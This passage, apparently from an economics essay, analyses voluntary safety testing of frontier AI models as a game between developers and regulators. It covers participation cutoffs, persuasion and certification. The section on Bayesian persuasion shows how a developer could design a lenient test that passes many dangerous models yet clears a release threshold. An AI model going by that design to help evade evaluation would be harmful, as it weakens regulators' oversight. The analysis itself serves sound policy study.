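If the developer's own estimate p is 5%, it expects the regulator's estimate after the test to average 17.9%. At p = 30% the expected figure is 33.7%, and at p = 40% it is 40%, so the developer expects no change. Above that, it expects the test to make the regulator more worried. A developer that wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible on average therefore gains from a costless test whenever p is below 40%. If it announces 5% and invites the testers in, observers can conclude that it is less worried than the regulator, but not that it believes 5%, because a developer that privately believes 30% would also have invited them.

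A cost narrows the range. Kartik and colleagues measure the cost of testing in the same units as the benefit, which here are percentage points of the regulator's estimate. A fee of 10 points is the most the developer would pay to lower the regulator's estimate by 10 points. A penalty for failing is a loss that follows an alarm, such as a canceled contract, on top of the damage to the regulator's opinion.

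| Cost to the developer | The developer agrees if its held estimate is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| Fee of 10 points | 24.1% |
| Fee of 20 points | 8.3% |
| Penalty of 50 points after an alarm | 19.6% |
| Penalty of 100 points after an alarm | 10.6% |

A developer would have to give up about 22 points, nearly everything it hopes to gain, to show that it believes the risk is 5% or less. The penalty deters more developers from taking the test than a flat fee of the same average size would. A developer that believes the risk is 5% expects an alarm 14% of the time, so it expects to lose 14 points on average from a 100-point penalty. With a flat fee of 14 points, every developer with an estimate below 17.8% would still be willing to take the test. The penalty lowers that cutoff to 10.6% because developers with higher estimates expect to fail more often and so expect to lose more.

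One of the two simplifications behind these cutoffs is that the regulator's estimate stays at 40% if the developer declines testing. If declining makes the regulator more suspicious, developers with worse private estimates will also agree, so agreeing will reveal less about a developer's estimate.

The other assumption is that the developer cares about the regulator's average estimate, but many decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose the regulator blocks any model whose estimated risk is above 10%. The regulator's estimate is 40%, so the model is already blocked, and even a developer that is 90% sure its model is dangerous should take a free test. It has an 18% chance of passing and can't be made worse off by failing, so its willingness to be tested is not evidence that the model is safe. Now suppose the threshold is 50%. The model is already allowed, and a developer that sincerely estimates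 the risk at 5% would be accepting a 14% chance of losing its permission with nothing to gain. It should decline, and its refusal wouldn't suggest that it thinks the risk is high. The second case is probably closer to reality in the United States, where a developer needs no federal permit to release a model.

Test results are not much better evidence of a developer's sincerity than its willingness to be tested. A pass is likely whether the developer privately estimates the risk at 5% or 30%. A longer record would help somewhat. Suppose a developer announces 5% for each of ten models, and its private estimates are accurate on average. It should expect about 1.4 alarms in ten tests if its private estimate is also 5%, and about 3.4 if it is 30%. But the sincere developer still has about a 15% chance of three or more alarms.

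Pomatto and colleagues studied how to expose an expert who may misrepresent what he knows. An honestly reported opinion is easy to test, because a tester can pick an event that the opinion makes very unlikely and reject the opinion if the event happens. But if a strategic expert may announce any opinion he likes, then for every test that reliably passes honest experts, he can choose his announcements at random in a way that will probably pass whatever the data, even if he knows nothing. Some tests can catch him if he must choose from a set of opinions that would come to agree given the same data. Ordinary probability models meet this condition, so a developer that published probabilities could in principle be caught over a long enough series of results, whereas no result could reject a claim that the risk is "low".

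### Gathering evidence in order to persuade

Economists have found the developer's motive in other settings. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser decides how hard to look for evidence to inform someone else's decision. The two want the same thing but start with different opinions about the facts. The more they differ, the harder the adviser looks, because an adviser who thinks the decision maker is mistaken expects the evidence to change her mind. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker does better to choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little than one who shares her view.

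They then add an adviser with different aims, which is closer to the position of a company that earns money from a release. When the evidence is public, the adviser's gain from obtaining it is

reduction in uncertainty + (2ρ − ρ²)µ² + 2ρbµ

Here µ is the difference between the adviser's opinion and the decision maker's, b is how far the adviser would want the decision to differ from the decision maker's if both knew the facts, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the quality of the evidence. If µ is zero, b drops out. An adviser who shares the decision maker's opinion but wants a different decision has no extra reason to seek evidence, since the adviser doesn't expect the evidence to favor that decision. A developer that announces 5% but privately shares the regulator's 40% is in this position. The formula for p likewise implies that this developer expects the regulator to stay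 at 40%.

If µ and b have the same sign, the last term is positive. Che and Kartik call such an adviser a zealot, meaning someone who wants a particular decision and also believes the facts will support it. A developer that wants to release its model and believes it is safe has both reasons to pay for tests. Its commercial interest therefore doesn't make its enthusiasm for testing suspect, but that enthusiasm isn't evidence that the model is safe.

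*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) shows what can happen when both sides have this motive. Two parties bargain over how to divide a sum, and each overrates its own bargaining position. Each expects events to prove it right and the other to give in, so both wait, even though both lose by waiting. They settle once learning has slowed so much that neither still hopes to change the other's mind, well before their views fully converge. If their views are firm enough from the start, they settle immediately, because neither expects to persuade the other. A review by Yildiz (2011) notes that these delays can cause considerable losses. A developer and a regulator who each favor another round of tests may be in a similar position, since each round takes time and both are sure that the next will settle the matter in their favor.

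In Hirsch's *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (2016), a principal and an agent share a goal but disagree about which policy will achieve it. The principal sometimes lets the agent try a policy she is sure is wrong, so that its failure will persuade him. A regulator that expects a test to raise an alarm has the same kind of reason to encourage it when the developer expects to pass, although a failed test does much less harm than a failed release.

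*Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) finds that shared beliefs within a firm lead to more delegation and less monitoring, but also to less experimentation and information collection. Similarly, a developer and a regulator that already agreed on a 5% risk would not need to persuade each other, and might leave the model untested even if both were wrong.

### Can rational people simply disagree?

So far the 5% and the 40% have been differing priors, and each side has known the other's. Many economic models rule this out by assuming that rational people start from a common prior and differ only because they have seen different things. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two such people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the posteriors must be equal. On this view, a regulator that hears the developer's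 sincere 5% should treat it as a sign of evidence the regulator hasn't seen and revise its 40%, and the developer should likewise revise its 5% on hearing the regulator's 40%. If they keep disagreeing openly, this view implies that they are unreasonable or that at least one doubts the other's word.

Che and Kartik defend differing priors by arguing that people often disagree openly, for example about how serious global warming is, and that such disagreement is sometimes more plausible than a difference in aims. This defense seems reasonable for frontier AI, where there are few past cases on which to base a shared prior. But the argument about testing doesn't depend on differing priors. Kartik and colleagues assume a common prior in their own applications and let private information create the difference in beliefs.

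In the running example, suppose that the developer and the regulator both start with a 40% estimate that the model is dangerous. The developer then runs an internal test that passes 95% of safe models and 7.5% of dangerous ones. A safe model is 12.67 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass lowers the developer's estimate to 5%. A failure raises it to 92.5%. The regulator knows that the developer has run the test but doesn't know the result. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer's estimate is now 5% and a 40% chance that it is 92.5%. These average to 40%, so the regulator's own estimate doesn't change.

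The developer could close the gap by proving that the model passed. Announcing 5% isn't enough, because the developer would want to announce 5% even if the model had failed. So the developer's estimate is still 5% and the regulator's is still 40%, as before, and the developer expects the outside 90% test to lower the regulator's estimate to 17.9% on average.

The regulator's forecast does change. With differing priors, the regulator expected the test to raise the developer's estimate from 5% to 13.8%. With private information, it doesn't know that the developer's estimate is 5%. Kartik and colleagues note in the 2019 version of their paper that only the informed party knows both beliefs. Since the developer knows everything the regulator does and more, the regulator expects the developer's estimate to average 40% both before and after the test. The regulator also has a reason to revise its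 own 40% estimate as soon as it learns whether the developer has agreed to the test, before any result comes in.

The cause of the gap also affects what else might close it. If the cause is private information, the developer could close the gap without an outside test by giving the regulator full access to its internal results. If the cause is differing priors, the regulator could read the same files and still be much more worried than the developer. Both causes probably contribute with frontier models, since developers hold back results for security reasons and people who have read the same public evidence still disagree about the danger.

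## Do more demanding tests attract developers or keep them away?

More demanding tests keep more developers away if the regulator draws the right conclusion from a refusal. Kartik and colleagues prove this with the validation theorem, in a theoretical model of optional testing. The developers with the most doubts about their own AI models stay away, so when testing is optional, a perfect test can catch fewer dangerous models than a mediocre one.

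### How the game works

Kartik and colleagues write about a worker or seller facing a market. Here, a developer replaces the worker or seller, and a regulator replaces the market. Probabilities now refer to safety instead of danger, so a higher number is better for the developer.

1. The developer and the regulator start from the same prior. The developer then learns something in private, which leaves it with a probability t that its model is safe. The regulator knows how t varies across developers but not what it is for this one.
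2. The developer takes the test, at a cost c, or declines.
3. The regulator sees which it did and, if there was a test, the result.
4. The developer's payoff is the regulator's posterior probability of safety, minus c if it took the test.

The regulator can update in two steps, first on the developer's decision and then on the result. A developer agrees to the test if

E_t[regulator's posterior after the test] − c > regulator's belief after a refusal

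where E_t is an average taken with the developer's own probabilities. The right-hand side is the same for every developer. The left-hand side rises with t, because a developer with a higher t expects to pass more often. So there is some cutoff t* above which developers take the test and below which they decline. The developer exactly at t*, the cutoff developer, is indifferent:

E_t*[regulator's posterior after the test] = average t of the developers below t* + c

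When the cutoff developer agrees to the test, it joins a group whose other members all have a higher t. The regulator can't tell them apart, so until the result comes in, it assumes each has the group's average t. That average is higher than the cutoff developer's own estimate of itself, so the developer expects the test to lower the regulator's opinion of it. It agrees anyway because refusing would put it in a group with a lower average.

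Suppose the evaluator improves the test. By the validation theorem, the cutoff developer expects the better test to lower the regulator's estimate further, towards t*. Refusing is worth as much as before, so this developer now prefers to refuse. In Kartik and colleagues' Proposition 1, the smallest and largest equilibrium cutoffs rise, or at least don't fall, when the test becomes more informative.

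### A worked example

Suppose t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and taking the test is as bad for a developer as losing 20 percentage points of the regulator's belief. Developers above a cutoff t* then have an average t of (1 + t*)/2, and those below it average t*/2.

With a test that is right 80% of the time, every developer takes part. The regulator starts out 50% confident that the model is safe and moves to 80% after a pass or 20% after an alarm. Even a developer that is sure its model is dangerous has a 20% chance of passing, so it expects the regulator's confidence to average 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. After the 20-point fee, the developer has 12 points left, while refusing the test would leave it with none.

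With a 90% test, the same developer expects the regulator's estimate of safety to average only 18%, which doesn't cover the fee, so it drops out. The cutoff settles at about t = 0.06. If a developer agrees to the test, the regulator puts the chance of safety at 53%, rising to 91% after a pass and falling to 11% after an alarm. The developer at the cutoff has about a 15% chance of passing, so it expects an average estimate of 23%. Subtracting the fee leaves 3%, the same as it would get by refusing.

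With a perfect test, a developer expects the regulator's estimate to equal the developer's own t on average. The cutoff t* solves t* − 0.2 = t*/2, so t* = 0.4.

| How often the test is right | Developers that decline | Regulator's probability of safety after a refusal | Share of all dangerous models that set off an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | None | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | None | 0% | 80% |
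| 90% | t below 0.06 | 3% | 79% |
| 95% | t below 0.25 | 12.5% | 53% |
| 99% | t below 0.37 | 19% | 39% |
| 100% | t below 0.40 | 20% | 36% |

(In the first two rows nobody declines, and the 0% is what the model assumes the regulator would think of a developer that did.)

The last column is not in Kartik and colleagues' paper, but it follows from the cutoffs. The perfect test catches every dangerous model that is submitted, but developers never submit 64% of dangerous models. Refusal also becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous as the test improves, because the developers who refuse are no longer just those with the very worst models.

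The regulator still learns much more from the perfect test than from the 80% test, because it also learns from refusals. Its average squared error in judging whether a model is safe is 0.25 with no test, 0.16 with the 80% test and 0.064 with the perfect test. The lowest error, about 0.061, comes from a test that is right roughly 97% of the time. So a regulator that can hold back a model when its developer refuses testing should prefer the demanding test. A regulator that can act only when a test raises an alarm might do better with the 80% test, and the voluntary American arrangements are closer to this second case.

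Kartik and colleagues point out that another advantage of better tests is that fewer developers pay for them. With the perfect test, only 60% do. Developers as a group gain nothing from the fees, because the regulator's posterior averages 50% across all developers whatever the test. Saving on fees matters most where information only affects who gets what, as in some labor markets. With frontier AI, the value of finding a dangerous model is probably far larger than the fees.

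### When is silence damning?

If the test were free, every developer would take it. Suppose the test is perfect and everyone below 0.4 refuses. Refusers then average 0.2, so a developer at 0.3 would rather take the test. Once everyone above 0.2 has taken it, the remaining refusers average 0.1, and the process continues until only the very worst developer has no reason to take the test. Economists call this unraveling. In the example, the fee stops it at 0.4, where a developer gains exactly 20 points, the amount of the fee, by being seen as a 40% developer instead of a 20% one.

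The argument predates the game. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they infer that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

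Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for what he calls persuasion games, one example being a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision maker adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the firm leaves out is very unfavorable, so the firm discloses everything. The result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the decision maker can tell when the firm is withholding something. A regulator can usually tell whether a developer has declined an official test, but it may never learn of a private test whose result the developer withheld.

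Real audiences are less skeptical than this. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, in which people disclosed private information when it was favorable and withheld it otherwise. Their audience thought too well of those who stayed silent, as the headline indicates.

The best performers can also choose not to disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that the best business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings. A well-regarded AI developer might likewise skip a test because it sees no need for one, and a regulator would then be wrong to assume the worst.

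### What if the regulator ignores refusals?

Proposition 1 depends on the regulator being skeptical of developers that refuse the test. The earlier table of fees and penalties used an assumption that is not in the paper, that a refusal leaves the regulator's estimate unchanged. Under that assumption, better tests attract more developers in the present example. The regulator's estimate for refusers stays at 50%. With the same 20-point fee, nobody takes the 80% test, developers with t above 0.81 take the 90% test, and those with t above 0.70 take the perfect test.

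Both results follow from the validation theorem. When the regulator ignores refusals, the cutoff developer has a higher opinion of its model than the regulator does, so it expects a better test to raise the regulator's opinion. When the regulator is skeptical, the cutoff developer benefits from the good opinion that other developers have earned, and it risks losing that benefit under a better test.

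Most real regulators are probably somewhere in between. An evaluator that wants to know whether a harder test would drive developers away should therefore find out what regulators conclude when a developer declines to be tested.

### What would a certifier that lives on fees sell?

A certifier that charges developers has its own reason to avoid demanding tests. Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that learns a seller's private information and chooses how much of it to reveal (*Information revelation and certification intermediaries*). In the class of markets he considers, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains.

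Kartik and colleagues extend this to sellers that don't fully know their own quality. Here the cost c is the certifier's price. At any given price, a less informative test attracts more customers, so a monopoly certifier that can offer only one test chooses the least informative one it can, even if better tests cost it nothing to run. If it can also set its price, it sells an uninformative test to everyone.

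In the example, a certifier could charge just under 50 points for the worthless test, because a developer that buys it looks average, at 50%, and one that refuses looks like the worst, at 0%. Every developer would pay and the regulator would learn nothing, even though everyone in the game knows that the test is worthless. The certifier could collect at most an average of 50 points per developer with the worthless test, 32 with the 80% test, about 20 with the 90% test and 12.5 with the perfect one.

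*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows that a certifier offering several contracts at different prices can get sellers to reveal everything they know through the contract they pick. In the simplest version, every contract buys the same empty certificate, and the price is whatever the resulting reputation is worth. A seller that pays more shows that it thinks better of its product, and no seller gains by picking another price. The certifier is less willing to produce new information, and sometimes produces none, because informative tests oblige it to leave more of the gains to high-quality sellers. A frontier developer's own beliefs would be useful to a regulator, but much of the danger lies in what the developer hasn't discovered, and this certifier would have little reason to look for it.

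Lizzeri also shows, however, that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose how good to make their products, and find that a certifier raises quality, though not to the level that full information would produce. A government institute or a non-profit group that doesn't depend on fees has less reason to compete for customers. But even an evaluator that wants only to inform the public needs developers to agree to be tested.

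### Can a vaguer grade tell the public more?

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, study such a public-spirited evaluator. It measures quality exactly and aims to minimize the public's average squared error, but firms can decline to be evaluated. Each firm already knows its own quality, unlike in Kartik and colleagues' model.

Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the cost is again 0.2. If the evaluator publishes exact scores, firms below 0.4 stay out, as they did with the perfect test. If it instead publishes exact scores above 0.4 and a bare "pass" for scores between 0.2 and 0.4, firms with a bare pass have an average quality of 0.3 and those without a certificate average 0.1. The difference just covers the cost, so every firm above 0.2 applies. The public knows as much as before about the best firms and more about the rest, and the average squared error in its estimates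 of quality falls by three quarters.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an honors scheme. They prove that when certification is voluntary and costly, the best policy is always either an honors scheme or plain pass-fail grading, never publishing exact scores. In the even-spread example, plain pass-fail informs the public less than exact scores when the cost of applying is low, but more once it passes about 0.32. With some distributions of quality and high enough costs, nobody applies under exact grading, but some still apply under pass-fail.

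Actual labels fit the pattern. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries for which Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All 5 mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. Harbaugh and Rasmusen acknowledge in an earlier draft, *Coarse Grades* (2014), that governments may find it easier to mandate labels for things that are easy to measure. Participation may therefore not be the whole explanation.

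For AI, this is a respectable argument for a certificate that says only "met the standard", but it has two weaknesses. Readers have to know how high the standard is, which they can't with the White House framework because it is unpublished. And firms in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model know their scores in advance, so none applies and fails. A frontier developer can fail unexpectedly, so it also matters whether the evaluator reports failures.

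### How well does the game fit frontier AI?

In the game, the regulator infers what a refusal means from the known distribution of t. With half a dozen frontier developers, a real regulator has no such distribution, and a developer might refuse the test in order to protect trade secrets or security details. Suppose half of all developers can't take the test for reasons unrelated to safety, and the regulator can't tell which. The cutoff below which the other half refuse the perfect test then rises from 0.40 to 0.63, because refusers now look 43% likely to be safe instead of 20%. Developers below about 0.41 refuse even the 80% test, which everyone took before. Refusals unrelated to safety make other refusals look less suspicious, so a regulator has good reason to address the concerns behind them, for instance by guaranteeing confidentiality.

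The game also includes only one test. Real developers can choose among evaluators or help design the test, so their choice of test is also informative.

The payoff rises linearly with the regulator's belief, and Proposition 1, like the earlier cutoffs, can fail if the payoff depends on a threshold instead. Suppose a developer gains only if the regulator becomes at least 95% sure that the model is safe. If everyone took the 80% test, a pass would bring the regulator only to 80%, so nobody would have a reason to pay for it. A pass on the 99% test would be enough. If clearing the threshold is worth 100 points, every developer with t above about 0.19 would pay 20 to take that test. The harder test then attracts more developers, even though the regulator is fully skeptical.

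Finally, the game can have several equilibria. Suppose confident developers are more common, with the density of t rising in proportion to t, so the average is 67%. The test is worthless and costs 50 points. If everyone takes it, a refuser looks like the worst developer, at 0%, so agreeing is worth 67 points, more than the test costs. If nobody takes it, a refuser looks average, at 67%, so agreeing can add at most 33 points, less than the test costs. Either pattern can therefore persist. (A third equilibrium, with a cutoff of one third, is unstable, and Kartik and colleagues note that Proposition 1 can reverse at unstable equilibria.) Participation may therefore depend on custom as much as on the test. A promise that several companies make at once, like the one in the Accord, might shift an industry from one pattern to the other, which could matter more than small changes in the tests' difficulty.

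### What changes if refusing carries a penalty?

A penalty for refusing the test has the same effect as reducing its cost, because the developer's decision depends only on the cost minus the penalty. In the original example with a perfect test, the cutoff is twice the cost minus twice the penalty. A 10-point penalty lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2, and a 20-point penalty leads every developer to take the test. Paying the developer's testing costs would have the same effect.

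The penalty needed for full participation rises with the difficulty of the test. It is zero for the 80% test, 2 points for the 90% test, 10.5 for the 95% test and 20 for the perfect test. With full participation, the perfect test catches every dangerous model instead of 36% of them. A regulator that can penalize refusal can therefore use a demanding test and exact scores, while one that relies on volunteers has to weigh difficulty against participation.

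However, penalties for withholding information can backfire. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) considers a seller that owes damages to buyers who later discover it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of discovery increase. According to *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024), other researchers call this a "pure-insurance effect". Buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, so the seller has less reason to disclose. The same paper proposes a way of settling such disputes under which greater liability does encourage disclosure. For AI, the insurance effect suggests fines paid to the state rather than damages paid to customers, since a fine doesn't insure anyone who relies on the model.

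Dahm, González and Porteiro find a different side effect when an agency looks for information that firms have withheld and fines them. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also leads firms to search for less information. A developer that fears a fine for hiding a bad internal result can protect itself by not running the internal test. A penalty for refusing an outside test avoids this problem, because the developer can't escape the penalty by staying ignorant.

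## What happens when the developer chooses the test in the open?

A developer that designs its own test can raise its chance of approval even if the regulator knows exactly how the test works and sees every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this kind of result for persuasion in general and illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. If he learns nothing, the judge acquits everyone, and if he always learns the truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The investigation that gets him the most convictions implicates every guilty defendant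 and three in seven innocent ones. The judge convicts everyone it implicates, which is 60% of all defendants, because half of them are guilty and that just meets her threshold. She reasons correctly, and she knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's posteriors average 30%. A posterior above 50% doesn't help the prosecutor any more than 50% does, so he adds innocent defendants to the implicated group until the posterior for that group falls to 50%.

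### The best test for clearing a threshold

Kamenica and Gentzkow write about courts, lobbying and drug trials, but a developer that needs permission to release an AI model is in much the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose the regulator starts with a 40% estimate that the model is dangerous, as before, and permits release if that estimate falls to 20% or less. The developer's best test for winning permission passes every safe model and 37.5% of dangerous ones. Of the regulator's 1,000 imagined models, all 600 safe ones pass, and so do 150 of the 400 dangerous ones. Since 150 of the 750 that pass are dangerous, a pass lowers the regulator's estimate to exactly 20%, which is just low enough to permit release.

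The regulator sees a 75% chance that a model will pass this lenient test, compared with 60% for a perfect test. The developer can't usefully raise that chance any further. If the test passed a larger share of dangerous models, the regulator would put the probability that a passing model is dangerous above 20%, and it would block every model that passed.

The lenient test is worth nothing to the regulator. The regulator's 20% threshold implies that it considers releasing a dangerous model four times as bad as blocking a safe one, so these errors can be scored as losses of 4 and 1. With no test, the regulator blocks every model and loses 0.6 on average. With the lenient test, it blocks no safe models but releases a dangerous one 15% of the time, so its average loss is still 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. The test that is right 90% of the time would cut the loss to 0.22, and a perfect test would cut it to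 zero.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method for finding the best result starts by plotting the developer's payoff against the regulator's belief. Here the payoff is 1 for beliefs up to 20% and 0 above that. The next step is to draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. This curve stays at 1 up to 20% and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 100%. Its height at the regulator's prior is the best chance of release that any test can offer, which is 0.75 at a prior of 40% and 0.5 at a prior of 60%.

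A developer can end up with roughly this kind of test without any trickery. If testers have only a week, they may miss a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, but a model without that ability will fail however long they try. Cutting the testing time therefore adds misses and hardly any false alarms, and misses don't stop a developer from staying under a threshold.

The argument does assume that the developer can't alter or bury the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic for drug trials, because leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and companies submit their designs to the Food and Drug Administration in advance. A developer could likewise file its test plan with the regulator before testing starts. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the freedom to withhold results would not help, provided that the regulator knows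 which test the developer ran and can verify whatever it discloses. (Tests that the regulator never hears about are another matter.)

### How much does a confident developer give up?

A developer that estimates the risk at 5% would expect a 96.9% chance of passing the lenient test and a 95% chance of passing the perfect one. The fee or the delay would probably matter more to it than this difference of less than two percentage points.

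The lenient test is the best choice whatever the developer's own estimate, but the loss from giving it up rises with that estimate. The loss equals 37.5% of the estimate, which is 11.3 points for a developer that holds 30% and 22.5 points for one that holds 60%. A regulator could use this difference by offering a faster decision to any developer that takes the perfect test. If developers valued the speed as much as 5 extra points of probability, those with estimates below 13.3% would accept and the rest would not.

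In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the developer has no private information, so the regulator learns nothing from its choice of test. Real developers do have private information, and the regulator may grow suspicious if a developer insists on the lenient test. If this suspicion raised the regulator's estimate to 50% before testing, a pass would lower it only to 27.3%, and the regulator would still block the model.

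The lenient test also works only if the developer knows the regulator's prior. If that prior is really 45%, a pass lowers it only to 23.5%, and the developer gains nothing. Kosterina studies a drug company that doesn't know the regulator's prior and designs its test for the least favorable one. A developer that wanted a pass to be enough for any prior up to 50% would choose a test that passed only 25% of dangerous models. By its own 5% estimate, this would lower its chance of passing by just 0.6 percentage points. A regulator that doesn't disclose its exact threshold may therefore get a stricter test, although the public would find it harder to judge what a pass means.

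### What if the payoff has no threshold?

The developer ranks the same tests differently if it wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible on average. In the table, the regulator's initial estimate is 40% and the developer's is 5%.

| Test | Regulator after a pass | Chance of release, according to the regulator | Chance of release, according to the developer | Average estimate the developer expects of the regulator |
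| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Right 70% of the time | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Right 90% of the time | 6.9% | 58% | 86% | 17.9% |
| Lenient | 20% | 75% | 96.9% | 22.5% |
| Perfect | 0% | 60% | 95% | 5% |

In the last column, the perfect test ranks first by a wide margin. The validation theorem guarantees its first place because it is more informative than any other test. The lenient test ranks third, behind the 90% test, but it ranks first when there is a threshold.

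Even with the threshold, the developer has reasons to avoid a noisy test. The 70% test is useless to it, and it prefers the 90% test to an 80% one because false alarms would block a model that it believes is safe. It therefore has good reason to pay for fewer false alarms, but once a pass is enough to secure release, it has no reason to pay for fewer misses, which the public should worry about most.

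Even without a threshold, the developer may not want a perfect test if there are more than two states. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, extend the theory to people who openly disagree. They find that when the payoff is linear in the other person's estimate, a perfect test is best if and only if the priors are likelihood-ratio ordered, with the person being persuaded more skeptical. Kartik and colleagues' theorem includes the "if" half. The "only if" half means that a developer facing a skeptical regulator can still have a reason to blur the results if their priors are not ordered this way.

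In the earlier example of disordered priors, the developer thinks any harm would probably be severe, while the regulator thinks it would probably be moderate. The developer expects the regulator's mean to fall to 0.35 after a test that reveals only whether the model is harmless, but only to 0.5 after a perfect test. The developer therefore gains by choosing a test that does not distinguish moderate from severe harm.

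Alonso and Câmara show that with three or more states, a linear payoff and almost any pair of priors, some test will help the person who designs it, even when the other side is already more optimistic than the designer. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose value is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, for a mean of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, for a mean of 1.7. The politician expects a perfect test to lower the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.1 on average. But a test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5 would lower the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.5 if it is and raise it to 1.83 if it isn't. The politician thinks the second result has a 90% chance, and so expects the bureaucrat's estimate to average 1.8, up from 1.7.

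An AI developer that accepts a fixed test with two states and a linear payoff must be less worried than the regulator. This inference does not hold when the developer commissions a test of its own design, because it may then be more worried than the regulator and still expect to gain.

### Why do sellers drift towards pass/fail certificates?

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a less open case, in which the seller doesn't know the quality of its product and chooses a test in private. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if it publishes the result. Any test may fail to produce a verifiable result, so a seller with a bad result can pretend that it has none.

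If the choice were public, the seller in this model would not care which test it took, because buyers would allow for whatever it might be hiding and the average price would be the same. When the choice is private, the seller picks the test and the disclosure policy that make silence look worst. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle. Suppose buyers expect test A, but silence would be a worse sign after test B. A seller could secretly take test B, publish any good result and stay silent about a bad one. Buyers would assume the silence followed test A and pay the higher price that goes with it. Every seller would do this, so buyers can't go on expecting test A. The same reasoning rules out every test except the one for which silence is the worst sign.

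Suppose that the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that a test can measure it exactly, and that one test in nine produces no usable result for reasons unrelated to quality. Developers then publish scores above 0.25 and withhold lower ones. For every silent developer that has no result to publish, two are hiding a low score. Average model quality is 0.5 in the first group and 0.125 in the second, so it is 0.25 across all silent developers.

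Suppose a certificate that says only "above 0.25" replaces the exact score. Silence still counts as 0.25, and developers with a certificate average 0.625, so developers do exactly as well on average as they did with exact scores. They will choose the certificate if it is even slightly cheaper or more reliable. In this model, a more precise test attracts developers only where the precision helps separate them from those that stay silent, so they have no reason to pay for finer distinctions among models that pass.

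In this example, the change raises the public's average squared error in judging quality from 0.021 with exact scores to 0.052 with the certificate. A model of quality 0.3 passes, so the public takes it for a 0.625 model, although it is much more like the models that fail. Raising the pass mark to about 0.54 would cut the error to 0.033. Developers won't raise it themselves, because each could gain by secretly switching to an easier test, so someone else has to set the minimum.

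DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers choose harder tests on their own in two situations. In the first, sellers already have good private information and want to set themselves apart from those with bad information. In the second, each further improvement in buyers' opinion is worth more to the seller than the last (a convex payoff). Either situation might apply to a leading AI developer, so pass marks may not always end up too low.

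### Thorough tests of one hazard and shallow tests of many

An outside test can also be too narrow, a problem the validation theorem often can't resolve. A thorough test of one hazard and a shallow test of many can't be ranked by informativeness, because neither is a noisier version of the other.

Suppose a model could be dangerous because it helps with cyberattacks or because it helps with biological weapons, and the two dangers are independent. The regulator puts the chance of each at 22.5%, so it puts the chance of at least one at 40%. The developer puts the chance of each at 2.5%, and of at least one at 5%. The threshold for release is still 20%.

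| Test | Regulator after a clean result | Average estimate the developer expects of the regulator | Chance of release, according to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect on cyberattacks, nothing on biological weapons | 22.5% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Right 80% of the time on each | 13.1% | 30.9% | 62% |
| Right 90% of the time on each | 6.2% | 21.6% | 77% |

The narrow test beats the 80% test and loses to the 90% test when judged by the average. It does nothing to improve the chance of release, though, because no result on cyberattacks can bring the regulator's estimate below the 22.5% it assigns to biological weapons. Which test is better depends on the numbers and on what the developer wants, and the developer can't use the theorem to find out.

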